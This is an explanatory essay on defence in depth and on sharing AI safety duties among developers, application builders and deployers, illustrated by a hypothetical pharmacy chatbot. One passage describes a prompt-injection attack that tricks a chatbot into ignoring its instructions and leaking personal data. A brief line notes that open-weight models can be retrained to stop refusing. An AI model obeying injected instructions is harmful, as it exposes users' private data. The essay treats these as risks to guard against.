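# Defence in depth across AI developers and deployers

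## Developers, deployers and layered safeguards

Defence in depth means layering several safeguards so that if one fails, another can still prevent the harm. A safeguard can be any technical, organisational or legal measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as a software filter or a rule requiring a second person's signature. Engineers developed the idea for nuclear power plants. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used it to argue that the companies that train AI models, the companies that build products from them and the organisations that use those products should each carry part of the responsibility for preventing harm.

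The claim concerns general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide variety of tasks and which other firms adapt for their own purposes. A model may pass through several organisations between its training and the people it affects. Policy writers call this sequence the value chain, with "upstream" meaning closer to training and "downstream" closer to use.

### A question about a dose

In a hypothetical supply chain, a developer sells online access to a language model. A developer is an organisation that trains a general-purpose model and supplies it to others or uses it itself. A software firm, the application builder, turns the model into a customer-service agent for pharmacies, a program that answers questions, looks up orders and arranges refunds. An online pharmacy puts the agent on its website, which makes the pharmacy the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system under its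 own authority.

A customer with a bad cold asks the agent how many paracetamol tablets she can take in a day. She does not mention the cold remedy she bought from the same pharmacy last week, which also contains paracetamol. The agent replies with the standard adult maximum from the packet. That answer is correct for most people, but she could overdose if she takes that much on top of the cold remedy.

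The developer made its decisions months earlier. It chose the training data and decided how the model should treat medical questions, for instance whether to answer them outright or first ask what else the person is taking. It also chose how to release the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey guided by more than 100 experts, lists the main options: staged release to limited groups, access through a controlled online service, and licences or use policies that prohibit certain applications. The developer sees its own test results and, if it runs the model on its own servers, perhaps some of the traffic from products that use it. It does not see this customer's order history, and it may not know that any pharmacy uses its model. But its changes have the widest effect, because retraining the model changes how it behaves in every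 product at once. A developer gives up much of this influence when it releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because others can then run and alter their copies without its involvement.

The application builder writes the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation and decides which records the agent can consult. It could have told the agent to pass every dose question to a pharmacist, or connected the agent to past orders so that the cold remedy came up. It can test the agent on real questions from pharmacy customers, put a filter between the model and the customer, or switch to another developer's model. But it did not see the model's training, and if it sells to many pharmacies, it has only a rough idea of how each pharmacy's staff will use the product.

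The pharmacy has the local knowledge, such as what the customer bought, which pharmacist is on duty and what customers complained about last month. It decides whether the agent should handle dose questions and whether a person reads the answers before they go out, and it can switch the agent off immediately. It probably cannot change the model, and it can adjust the agent only through the settings that the builder provides. The customer sees a chat window with the pharmacy's logo. She chooses what to mention and whether to follow the advice, but she cannot tell whose decision shaped it.

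Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find the same uneven spread of knowledge in AI supply chains generally. Developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how others will use them. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise it for the settings where harm occurs. The organisation that uses the system understands that use best but may not know about faults that someone earlier in the supply chain has already found. In their account, suppliers fail to pass on warnings because they keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality, or because they do not realise that they have created a risk. Sometimes the risk exists only in the combination of several firms' technologies and appears when the system goes into use. The paracetamol answer is an example.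 Using a model that quotes packets accurately, giving the agent no access to past orders and letting it answer the pharmacy's customers alone are each defensible choices, but the combination is dangerous.

Real products are already close to the invented one. The Canadian retailer Loblaw launched a health chatbot in September 2026 and says it processed more than 100,000 questions in its first week, according to The Canadian Press' *Loblaw's PC Health launches chatbot as more people turn to AI* (2026). Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, supplies clinics and health systems with agents that can now manage incoming patient calls on their own. Its health customers say up to 60 percent of such calls are routine, including medication reminders and refills, according to Kayser's *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (2026).

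### Who counts as what

Amazon also shows that a firm's role depends on the activity. It is an application builder when it sells phone agents to a hospital. In its own shop, its role is similar to the pharmacy's: a Prime member who asks Amazon about a symptom can get a clinician's response and have a prescription delivered, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Fills the Prescription ChatGPT Can’t* (2026). A company that trained a model, built a shopping assistant from it and ran the assistant on its own website would be developer, application builder and deployer at once. The layers might still exist as separate teams with separate checks, but they would answer to the same management.

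EU law divides the chain differently. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, already applies in part and will take full effect in August 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name or trademark. In the pharmacy case, the developer is therefore the provider of a model, and the application builder is the provider of a system. The Act also uses the term "downstream provider" for a provider that integrates a model into a system, whether the model is its own or comes from a supplier under contract.

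A "deployer" in the Act is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. So the pharmacy is a deployer, but its customer is not. If the pharmacy had commissioned the agent and put it into service under its own brand, it would also meet the definition of "provider". *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps shifts like this between roles.

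These words have other meanings in the literature. Reed and colleagues reserve "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model, and call the pharmacy the "user". Bengio and colleagues use "AI developer" for any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems, which includes the application builder. A sentence such as "deployers should test for dangerous errors" can therefore refer to different companies depending on who wrote it.

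### From reactors to cheese to AI

Military commanders have long layered their defences, using multiple forces and means instead of relying on one. Nuclear engineers started with physical barriers between radioactive material and the environment. Barriers alone gave too little assurance because they need protection themselves, so designers gradually added successive levels of defence behind and around them. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an expert group that advises the agency, describes how the scheme grew from three levels to five, partly through lessons from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

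The first level is careful design and construction, which keep abnormal operation rare. The second level, control and surveillance systems, deals with the faults that still occur. The third, engineered safety features and accident procedures, controls the kinds of accident the designers planned for. The fourth, accident management, limits severe accidents beyond the design, and the fifth, emergency response outside the plant, reduces the consequences of a radioactive release. Each level comes into play when the one before it fails. Prevention has priority because a plant's behaviour becomes harder to predict the further it departs from normal conditions.

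The expert group treats the independence of the levels as a key element, so that a failure at one does not spread to the next. It singles out fire, flooding and earthquakes as events that could impair several levels together. It also says that having several layers does not justify running a plant with one of them missing.

In Utah, a chatbot called Doctronic renews prescriptions online under a state programme that waives some legal requirements. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that human doctors reviewed every refill order during the first phase, but that in July 2026 the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had already asked for a halt, citing side effects and drug interactions. The protection that remains when the software errs depends heavily on whether the doctors' review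 is a temporary test or a permanent layer of defence.

Most of the nuclear levels sit inside a single plant with a single operator, whereas an argument about AI value chains needs layers held by separate organisations. A closer nuclear precedent came after the Fukushima Daiichi accident of 2011. The same advisory group observed that an advanced industry, an experienced regulator and international peer reviews had together failed to prevent the accident. Its 2017 report, the IAEA's *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems*, extends layering from equipment to institutions. It says that industry, the regulator and stakeholders, including workers and the public, should each be strong enough to challenge the others, independent of them and open to them. The group still leaves primary responsibility for safety with the operating organisation, so layers held by several organisations need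 not carry equal duties.

Most people now associate defence in depth with an image from the psychologist James Reason. His article for doctors, *Human error* (Reason, 2000), compares each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but unlike the holes in real cheese, they keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice does not normally cause harm, which occurs when the holes in many slices momentarily line up and let a hazard reach the victim.

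Reason traces the holes to two sources. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the patient or the system. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and they can lie dormant for years until an active failure and a local trigger expose them. If the pharmacy does have a pharmacist check the agent's answers, and at the end of a long shift he approves the paracetamol reply without reading it, that is an active failure. The pharmacy's decision to staff the night shift with one person is a latent condition, and so is a builder's instruction that the agent should keep replies short and avoid follow-up questions. The agent fits the scheme awkwardly because it talks to the customer directly, as a person behind the counter would, but its errors stem from decisions in design and training. Reason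 argues that people can find and fix latent conditions before anything happens, whereas nobody can foresee the exact form of most active failures. Some of those latent conditions arise upstream of the deployer, and others in its own management.

Bengio and colleagues define defence in depth for AI as a combination of technical, organisational and societal measures that form layers of independent safeguards across development and deployment. They compare it to protection against infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail some of the time but together can still cut the risk of infection substantially. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also used this comparison. It suits AI better than a reactor does in one respect, because people who wash their hands and people who wear masks protect the same population without a common manager. Some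 layers lie outside the AI model, such as controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack. Bengio and colleagues note that the approach mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less against systemic risks such as labour market disruption.

That definition doesn't specify who should be responsible for the layers, and a developer can build quite a few by itself. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts defence in depth with a "unitary model" of safety, the search for one extremely dependable technique, and cites Google DeepMind and OpenAI as companies that have adopted the layered approach. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) covers five practices among leading developers: filtering the data before training, adjusting the model's behaviour afterwards, monitoring use, restricting access and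 evaluating the model before release. A single company can do all five. The case for shared responsibility therefore has to show that dividing the layers among organisations adds protection, which depends partly on how often the safeguards fail together. A patient-safety glossary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says that weaknesses in health care's defences coincide more often than they would if they were independent.

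### Responsibility, liability and the argument for sharing

In this debate, responsibility means a duty to prevent or reduce a harm, which a party holds before anything has gone wrong. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm after it has happened. The pharmacy has a responsibility to have someone check dose advice, and it is liable if the customer falls ill and a court orders it to compensate her.

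Safety duties and liability for harm often go together, since courts commonly ask whether a defendant neglected a duty, but either can exist without the other. A pharmacy that skips its checks for a year may owe no compensation if nobody comes to harm, though a regulator could still fine it. Conversely, some product laws make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even when it took reasonable care. A legislature could therefore give duties to every firm in the chain but let an injured customer claim her whole loss from just one of them, or it could leave safety practice to the firms' own judgement and divide liability among them.

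The argument for sharing is about responsibility in the first place. In its barest form it runs:

1. Many harms from AI arise in the deployment phase, the period after a system's release, as opposed to its training and testing.
2. No single party can prevent all of these harms.
3. When different parties hold safeguards in layers, fewer harms get through.

Therefore developers, application builders and deployers should share the responsibility for preventing harm.

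The argument moves from premises about what happens to a conclusion about what ought to happen, so it also rests on the usually unstated assumption that a legal or professional duty will get each party to maintain its safeguard, and that this will be worth the burden. Someone could accept every premise and still expect firms with part of a duty to leave the work to one another. The fact that no party can prevent every harm also doesn't mean that their shares of the duty should be similar in size, because one party might be able to prevent nearly all harms. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped fund, want duties to follow each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, and on that basis they would keep the organisation using the AI as the primary responsible party.

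Not everyone thinks developers and deployers should share responsibility equally. Some place the main duty on model developers, because they control the component that every downstream product shares and can fix a fault there once for everyone. Others place the main defences at the point of use, where people know the setting and can stop a harm whichever model is used.

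## The case for sharing responsibility along the chain

Regulators usually place a duty on an organisation because it can foresee a risk and act on it. Supporters of shared responsibility accept that principle but argue that no organisation in an AI value chain satisfies it for the whole system. Reed and colleagues make this case most fully. Drawing on two other legal scholars, Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, they argue that whoever answers for a system should know its risks and be able to control them at the same time.

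### Divided knowledge

Reed and colleagues start from the point that "no single actor in the chain has a complete picture". The developer knows its model's limits but not how it will be used, while the deployer knows the setting but not the model. The application builder between them does not fully understand how the model's built-in safeguards work and can't know what each pharmacy will decide to do with the product next year. The pharmacy then relies on both firms' assumptions without having seen them. Reed and colleagues object that most current regulation places the duties on the organisation using the AI, which must answer for risks it cannot understand or control.

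Reed and colleagues doubt that contracts work well in practice as a way for the companies to share what they know. The pharmacy could demand a list of known faults from the builder, and the builder could demand one from the developer. But confidentiality gets in the way, and suppliers resist making promises about agents whose unwanted actions are hard to predict. The buyer also has to know what to ask for, and a pharmacy that has never heard of models answering medical questions without asking for context will not write a clause about it.

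Bargaining power also matters. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* summarises a discussion in Singapore among people from industry, government and academia, which Google's philanthropic arm funded. Participants worried that deployers with few developers to choose from would face "take it or leave it" terms. They also described the opposite problem, in which deployers unsure of their legal obligations press developers for more information than necessary.

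Disclosure rules could partly remedy this ignorance, which limits its force as an argument for sharing responsibility. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms that outsource their IT to ensure the supplier discloses problems likely to affect its service, cooperates with the regulator and gives auditors access. According to Reed and colleagues, this has led suppliers to offer contract terms written for the financial sector. If similar rules got developers to share what they know, a well-informed deployer could carry much more of the duty alone. But disclosure cannot reveal a risk that neither company has noticed because it exists only in the combination of their products. A pharmacy that learns of a fault in a model also does not gain the power to retrain it.

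### What the US government heard

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, asked the public how to hold AI companies accountable. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) records that commenters gave good reasons for placing responsibility on either developers or deployers. Developers make critical early decisions, have privileged knowledge and may be best placed to manage certain risks. Deployers choose where a system is used, which affects what harm it does. They may also fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), which can reduce its dangers or make them worse.

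Many commenters therefore wanted accountability to cover a system's whole life, "lodging responsibility with AI system actors in accordance with their roles". NTIA agreed that developers and deployers should both be accountable. It also wanted developers to tell deployers which uses they intended, and deployers to report back on their changes and what happened, so that developers can adjust their systems.

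Two of the comments raised a similar worry about testing, but the remedy in the first would add work for deployers and the remedy in the second would add work for developers. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argued that audits before deployment are insufficient because they may miss how a system behaves in a particular setting. ARC, a research group, agreed that testing a system under its intended conditions is not enough, but it wanted much broader testing before release, including attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour by fine-tuning the model.

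The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, disagreed, saying regulators should focus on the operators who deploy algorithms because they make the most important decisions about how algorithms affect society. NTIA based its conclusion on arguments from people who chose to write in, many with a stake in the outcome. The conclusion supports giving both developers and deployers a duty, but NTIA said little about how large each share should be and left others to settle the details of who should do what.

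### Layers outside the model

Some protection has to come from organisations that neither train nor deploy the AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that technical safeguards may fail in use, and that some risks beyond any developer's control appear only when AI systems interact with one another or with institutions such as hospitals and banks.

These outer layers can help against an AI-assisted cyberattack, whichever model the attacker used. Requiring staff to confirm logins on a second device makes the attacker less likely to get in. Dividing the network into sections allows the target to isolate the infected part and keep critical operations running. Offline backups let it rebuild without paying a ransom, and reporting the attack to the authorities can help others prepare. Bengio and colleagues caution that there is little concrete evidence about how well most such measures work against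 harms from AI. They also expect organisations to underinvest in them, since much of the benefit goes to others. That is a reason to make someone responsible for taking these measures, though it doesn't show that doing so would achieve much.

Policy writers have gradually sought to involve more kinds of organisation. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) set out defence in depth for developers of the most advanced models, and left for future work a version that would include chip suppliers, operators of critical infrastructure and national security authorities. In 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published voluntary guidance for enterprises throughout the AI value chain. The OECD asks them to build responsible conduct into their policies, look for actual and potential harms, prevent or reduce them, track the results,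 communicate what they did and help remedy harm where appropriate. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidance covers companies that build AI, companies that use it in their own operations, investors, and suppliers of data and computing power.

### Who can run which safeguard

The case for sharing is stronger if each party holds a safeguard that nobody else could easily run in its place.

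A developer makes the training and release decisions. If it also keeps the model on its own servers, it can correct a fault for every customer at once, look for misuse across many customers' traffic, and close the accounts responsible. Participants in the discussion that Norhashim summarises thought developers were often best placed to make changes after a systemic failure.

The application builder controls what an agent can reach. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent that can only read a company's database from one that can also change it, and recommends limiting tools and access at the planning stage. The builder also has to watch its own updates. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the framework, revised in May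 2026, now recommends formal procedures for managing changes because a small modification can have larger effects as a system becomes more complex.

Deployers decide whether to give a task to an AI system at all. They can also introduce the system gradually, watch what it does with real customers and require a person's approval before it does something irreversible. But Bengio and colleagues warn that human review is often impractical when decisions are fast or very numerous, and that reviewers tend to trust the system more than they should (automation bias). According to Baker McKenzie, the revised Singapore guidance suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the AI and how long they take. A pharmacist who approved every answer within two seconds would stand out in those figures.

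Users know things about themselves that nobody else in the chain knows, and they can report an answer that seems wrong. IMDA wants organisations to tell users what an agent can do, which data it can access and what the users themselves are responsible for. Users are probably the least dependable layer. Norhashim describes them as psychologically distant from an AI system's controls, which leads them to trust the system too much and to feel less responsible for the outcome.

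Infrastructure providers operate the computers that models and applications run on. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, makes them responsible for keeping intruders out, notifying customers of incidents on the platform and giving them tools to control access. They also keep each customer's processes separate so that a break-in does not spread. These measures protect the system from outsiders but do little about bad answers from a system that is running normally.

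Governments can force companies to share information they would otherwise keep private for competitive reasons. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The supplier then has to submit annual self-assessments and take part in tests and incident exercises. Reed and colleagues expect all the major model suppliers to become candidates for designation once British finance depends on them. They also warn that a government may object to another country regulating its companies, and that regulators may lack expertise that exists mainly inside the AI companies.

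### The wrong dose, layer by layer

In the pharmacy example, the agent gave the standard paracetamol maximum to a customer who was also taking a cold remedy containing paracetamol. The safeguards available to each party would have performed very differently.

| Party | Safeguard | Would it catch the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests of medical accuracy before release | Probably not, because the answer matches the packet |
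| Developer | Training the model to ask what else the person is taking | Yes, unless the builder has told the agent to avoid follow-up questions |
| Application builder | A filter that blocks false or dangerous statements | Probably not, because the statement is true for most people |
| Application builder | Access to past orders | Yes, but only if the customer bought the cold remedy from this pharmacy |
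| Pharmacy | A pharmacist's review | Yes, if the pharmacist checks her orders or asks her |
| Customer | Reading the label on the cold remedy | Yes, if she reads it and makes the connection |
| Infrastructure provider | Access controls and separation of customers' data | No, because the system is working normally |
| Government | A duty to report incidents | Not this time, but it could prevent a repeat |

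Every safeguard that works does so by bringing in information about the second medicine, which only the customer and the pharmacy's records can supply. The developer can help by training the model to look for it. The pharmacist's review is weaker than it appears, because the answer he sees is correct for the question on his screen. Bengio and colleagues give a harder medical case, in which a model discusses whether a 75-year-old woman with kidney disease and a history of falls should take warfarin, a blood thinner. They write that even an experienced doctor would need time and careful attention to evaluate the response. A tired pharmacist with a queue of messages might approve both answers.

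The table would look different for another kind of error. If the model had invented a dose, the developer's tests would have had a good chance of finding it, and a pharmacist would probably have noticed it at a glance.

Responding to harm also depends on several parties. If the customer reports that she fell ill, the pharmacy can stop the agent from answering dose questions within minutes, but only on its own website. The builder may need a few weeks to connect the agent to past orders, and can then protect the customers of every pharmacy it supplies. The developer may take months to change how the model handles medicines, but the change could reach products unknown to the other two companies. The builder and developer can make these fixes only if the pharmacy tells the builder and the builder tells the developer, so NTIA's proposal for reporting back up the chain matters as much as the safeguards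 themselves.

### The cloud comparison

Cloud computing already has a model for dividing duties of this kind, in which the split of security work depends on what the customer rents. If a company rents bare servers ("infrastructure as a service"), the provider looks after the buildings, machines and network, while the customer looks after the software and data it puts on them. If it rents a finished application ("software as a service"), the provider does most of the technical work, and the customer remains responsible for its data and for how its staff use the product. Between the two is "platform as a service", in which customers build their own applications from ready-made parts.

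CoSAI adapts this scheme to AI. Existing versions, including one from Microsoft, had three layers, which CoSAI expands to five: business use, information, application, platform and model. The additions cover industry-specific rules and the supply of models, including their training data. CoSAI then sorts the parties into eight roles and calls for "exactly one accountable party per component to prevent overlaps".

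CoSAI's main example is a prompt injection attack, in which an attacker's message tricks a customer-service chatbot into ignoring its instructions and revealing personal data from a connected database. CoSAI holds the developer accountable for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for containing the damage, and the application builder for the checks that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deployer is accountable for deciding which data the chatbot could use and for responding to the incident. CoSAI hopes this division will replace mutual blame with the question of "which layer's controls failed, and who owns remediation for each".

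The division of responsibility depends on the type of service. If the pharmacy buys a finished agent, CoSAI makes the application builder accountable for the standing instructions, including the one to avoid follow-up questions. If the pharmacy builds its own agent on a rented platform, the pharmacy is responsible for those instructions. The division also depends on how independently the agent acts. When a person starts each action, the organisation using the agent is mainly accountable. As the agent acts more freely, accountability shifts towards the application builder, and for the most independent agents the supplier of the agent platform shares it.

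The comparison helps find jobs that nobody has taken on, but it fits AI less well than it fits ordinary cloud services. A cloud provider can encrypt a disk and prove it, whatever the customer stores there. A developer can't vouch for a model's behaviour in the same way, because that behaviour depends on the instructions and questions the model receives. Dividing a system into components also works poorly in the pharmacy case, because the danger came from how the components combined. CoSAI's rule would probably make the application builder responsible for the missing link to past orders, but it was the pharmacy that decided to let the agent answer on its own.

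Making one party accountable for each component can also conflict with defence in depth. Safety engineers want layers to overlap, so that two parties look for the same danger from different positions. The rule still allows this if each party owns its own check, for instance if the builder's link to past orders and the pharmacist's review both look for doubled medicines. But a company that reads the rule as a way to avoid duplicated work could remove the second check because someone else already has the job. CoSAI itself departs from the rule for highly independent agents, making the platform supplier and the application builder jointly accountable.

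CoSAI sets no consequences for a party that neglects its share of the responsibility, and leaves those to regulation and contracts. Contracts have to be negotiated, and small deployers already find it hard to negotiate for information from large suppliers.

Other comparisons would divide responsibility differently. According to Norhashim, the Singapore participants asked whether a developer resembles a supplier of raw materials, with limited liability for particular uses, or a manufacturer of components, whose design choices affect the finished product. Some compared the developer to a university, which educates its graduates but is not responsible for what they do. The cloud comparison assumes that the developer keeps some duties after the sale, which is part of what the three camps dispute.

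### One company in both roles

The argument from divided knowledge is much weaker when the same company trains a model and offers it directly to the public. CoSAI counts ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the products whose provider manages everything from the infrastructure to the application. If the pharmacy's customer asks one of these chatbots about paracetamol instead, there is no separate builder or pharmacy. The company knows the model's limits and can study how people use it. It still doesn't know what is in her medicine cabinet, but neither does any other company in this shorter chain.

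Norhashim recommends attaching duties to each phase of a system's life, because one organisation can be developer, deployer and user at once. Such an organisation would then have to test the model as its developer and monitor it as its deployer. This preserves the safeguards but does not make them independent, because executives who want to launch the model can overrule both the testing team and the monitoring team.

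Supporters can answer that other parties should then supply the missing independence. NTIA includes evaluators, testers and auditors in the value chain, and says that some systems should not be used until they have been independently evaluated. But Bengio and colleagues find that external assessments of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks remain limited, and that no standardised audits exist. For a company that both develops and deploys a system, shared responsibility therefore comes close to the rival view that the developer should carry the main duty.

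### A model its developer cannot see

Once a developer has published an open-weight model, the developer cannot recall it or see what people ask it on their own machines. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

Almost everything the developer can contribute therefore has to come before release. It can release the model in stages, or test what happens when someone deliberately retrains it for harmful purposes. It can also remove harmful material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also weaken useful abilities. Websites that host models can take down dangerous versions, which stops many casual users but not someone who has already saved a copy.

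Openness reduces the division of knowledge in one respect, because a builder that can examine and alter a model depends less on what its developer discloses. Norhashim notes that this could justify a smaller share of liability for the developer. But access is useful only to a builder with the skill to use it. CoSAI gives an organisation that runs an open model on rented servers "complete responsibility for model safety and security", and acknowledges that this demands more expertise.

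Filtering dangerous material out of the training data would not prevent the paracetamol error, since the agent needs information about the standard dose. Suppose the company that built the pharmacy's agent downloaded an open-weight model two years ago, and the developer has since published a version that prompts users about their other medicines. The developer does not know the pharmacy exists. The builder would have to learn of the new version, test it with the agent and install it. A builder with five employees and no specialist in language models may do none of these things.

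## The case for placing the main duty on model developers

The company that trained a language model can retrain it, which a software firm with five employees cannot do. Supporters of a developer-first approach argue from this difference in capacity. They say the law should turn to the developer first, because a safeguard inside the model can still work when someone downstream is careless. Their position doesn't require them to deny that pharmacies and software firms have duties too.

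### One fix, many products

If the developer in the pharmacy example trains its model to ask about other medicines, it also protects customers of products whose makers never thought about doubled medicines. If the developer does nothing, each application builder has to find the problem alone. If 500 firms build on the model and each has a 95 percent chance of finding and fixing the problem, about 25 products would still have it.

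Gaps in deployers' safeguards matter more when misuse is deliberate, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can try product after product until one provides it. If 100 products each had a 99 percent chance of refusing him, and those chances were independent, the chance that all of them refused would be only 37 percent. A model that had never acquired the relevant skills would be of little use to him in any product.

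Some measures are also available only to the model's developer. A company building a product on a model can put a filter around it, but what the model learns depends on the developer, who chooses the training data and pays for the training. A pharmacy supplier, for example, will not repeat that work to remove one fault.

A model developer's choices can affect other companies' products and models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, publishes open-weight models under the name Kimi. According to Fortune (2026), the programming-software company Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, and the delivery company DoorDash gives lower-level work to Kimi K2.6. Thinking Machines, a competing developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the training data for its own model. A flaw in Kimi could therefore affect a competitor's model as well as products built directly on Kimi, while a later fix would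 protect only the companies that installed it.

### Harms that no deployer could stop

A pharmacist who uses a model can phone the customer after noticing a wrong dose, but cannot stop a stranger from using the same model to plan an attack on a power grid. If the stranger runs a downloaded copy, the attacker is also the deployer, so a duty on deployers does nothing to prevent the attack.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argue that developers should carry the main duty for preventing the most severe harms, because action by deployers or users "would come too late or operate at too small a scale". They mean risks in which the AI itself directly enables the harm, including weapons, cyberattacks and misalignment, where a system pursues goals that conflict with those of the people it should serve. The same model can help someone break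 into a network, write disinformation and speed up weapons research, so a single measure applied to the model can reduce several dangers.

The case for placing the main duty on model developers is strongest when the harm depends on an ability that few models have and the victims have little protection of their own. A hospital has some protection against cyberattacks, such as offline backups, but it can do much less against an engineered virus.

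### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues reached their view after running a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers in between. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries, mostly researchers and policy specialists. The first round, in September 2025, collected ratings and optional written reasons. In October and November, participants saw how others had voted, read their reasons and could change their own ratings. In total, 214 people completed all three rounds.

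The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and fraud to AI-enabled weapons. Experts gave detailed ratings only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each risk, they rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). The actors were developers of general-purpose models, developers of specialised AI, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance bodies (including governments, regulators and organisations that write technical standards), users, and people affected by AI who may not use it themselves.

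The experts gave developers of general-purpose models median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all 24 risks, and gave governance bodies the same on most. They gave affected people responsibility medians of 2 to 3 on most risks, although they rated them and users the most vulnerable groups, with medians of 4 to 5. Saeri and colleagues point out the same mismatch in other industries. Airline passengers suffer most when a plane crashes, but engineers, manufacturers and regulators have the main responsibility for preventing crashes.

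Saeri and colleagues describe the ratings for deployers as "moderate to high" across many risks, which corresponds to about 3 to 4 on their scale. The gap between developers and deployers may therefore be only about a point on many risks, smaller than the study's headline suggests. The experts also agreed least on ratings in the middle of the scale. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90 percent of answers fell within one point of the median, and the panel reached consensus more often on who was primarily responsible than on who was moderately responsible.

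The study's categories don't fully match the pharmacy example. A "deployer" is any organisation that puts AI into a product or service, for its own staff or customers, so both the application builder and the pharmacy are deployers. But a pharmacy that bought a finished agent and changed nothing could also count as a "user", defined as someone who relies on an AI system without significantly modifying it. Saeri and colleagues call users' responsibility at most moderate in one passage and moderate to high in another.

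In their written comments, many of the experts who favoured placing the main duty on developers argued that developers control how a model is designed. One compared AI to social media, where individuals share false stories but the platforms "are the best point of intervention". The comparison works better for a company that runs its own chatbot than for one that publishes an open-weight model, because a social media platform can see and delete what people post, while the publisher of an open-weight model has no such control over copies that other people run.

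Others disagreed. One, commenting on discrimination, wanted users to carry more responsibility than general-purpose developers, arguing that if the law blamed manufacturers for knife crime, "eventually they'll just make blunt knives". Another thought infrastructure providers deserved high responsibility ratings because developers of specialised products often switch on a cloud platform's bias detection and trust it to work. This expert also wanted users to check sources and review outputs, since developers and platforms cannot deal with every bias before a system reaches users.

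The experts also estimated how likely each risk was to cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of doing so within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. For dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5 percent, falling to 12 percent if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. Even with such precautions, five risks stayed above 10 percent. These included weapons and cyberattacks, but also environmental harm and inequality, where a safer model would make less difference.

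These probabilities may be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting did. About 79 percent of the sample came from Europe or North America. The study's funder, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, is more likely to deploy general-purpose models than to develop them, so it has an interest in who carries the duty. The bank reviewed the study's design but, according to the paper, did not influence the collection or interpretation of the data.

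### Opinion about duty and evidence about prevention

A survey of this kind can show what informed people believe after hearing one another's reasons. It is decent evidence that specialists in AI risk expect more from developers than from the public, but it can't show which party would have prevented a given harm.

Part of the difficulty is that the question asked for a single rating of responsibility, which Saeri and colleagues defined for participants as a combination of an obligation to act, the skills and resources to act, and a causal part in the harm. An expert might have given developers a 5 because they create the danger, even if she thought a regulator or a bank was better able to stop it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the disagreement over responsibility as largely about values, which more data would not settle.

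They also did not ask which safeguards work. An earlier survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), asked 76 experts in areas including AI safety, critical infrastructure and discrimination about 27 measures. Three had the most support, each with more than 60 percent agreement in all four risk areas surveyed. Two, outside audits of a model and risk assessments, happen before release, which supports placing a duty on developers. The third, reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, depends partly on organisations that see a system in use. This survey comes closer to the question of prevention, but it too measured only what experts expected to work.

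Saeri and colleagues want developers and governance bodies to keep the primary responsibility, with other parties adding layers of defence "rather than replacing them". Responsibility would then be shared, but very unequally, and regulators would have a larger role than the phrase "developer-first" suggests.

### Safeguards that travel with a model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the filters around it or retrain it to stop refusing requests. A model that never learned something dangerous is harder to misuse, because an attacker has to teach the model that first.

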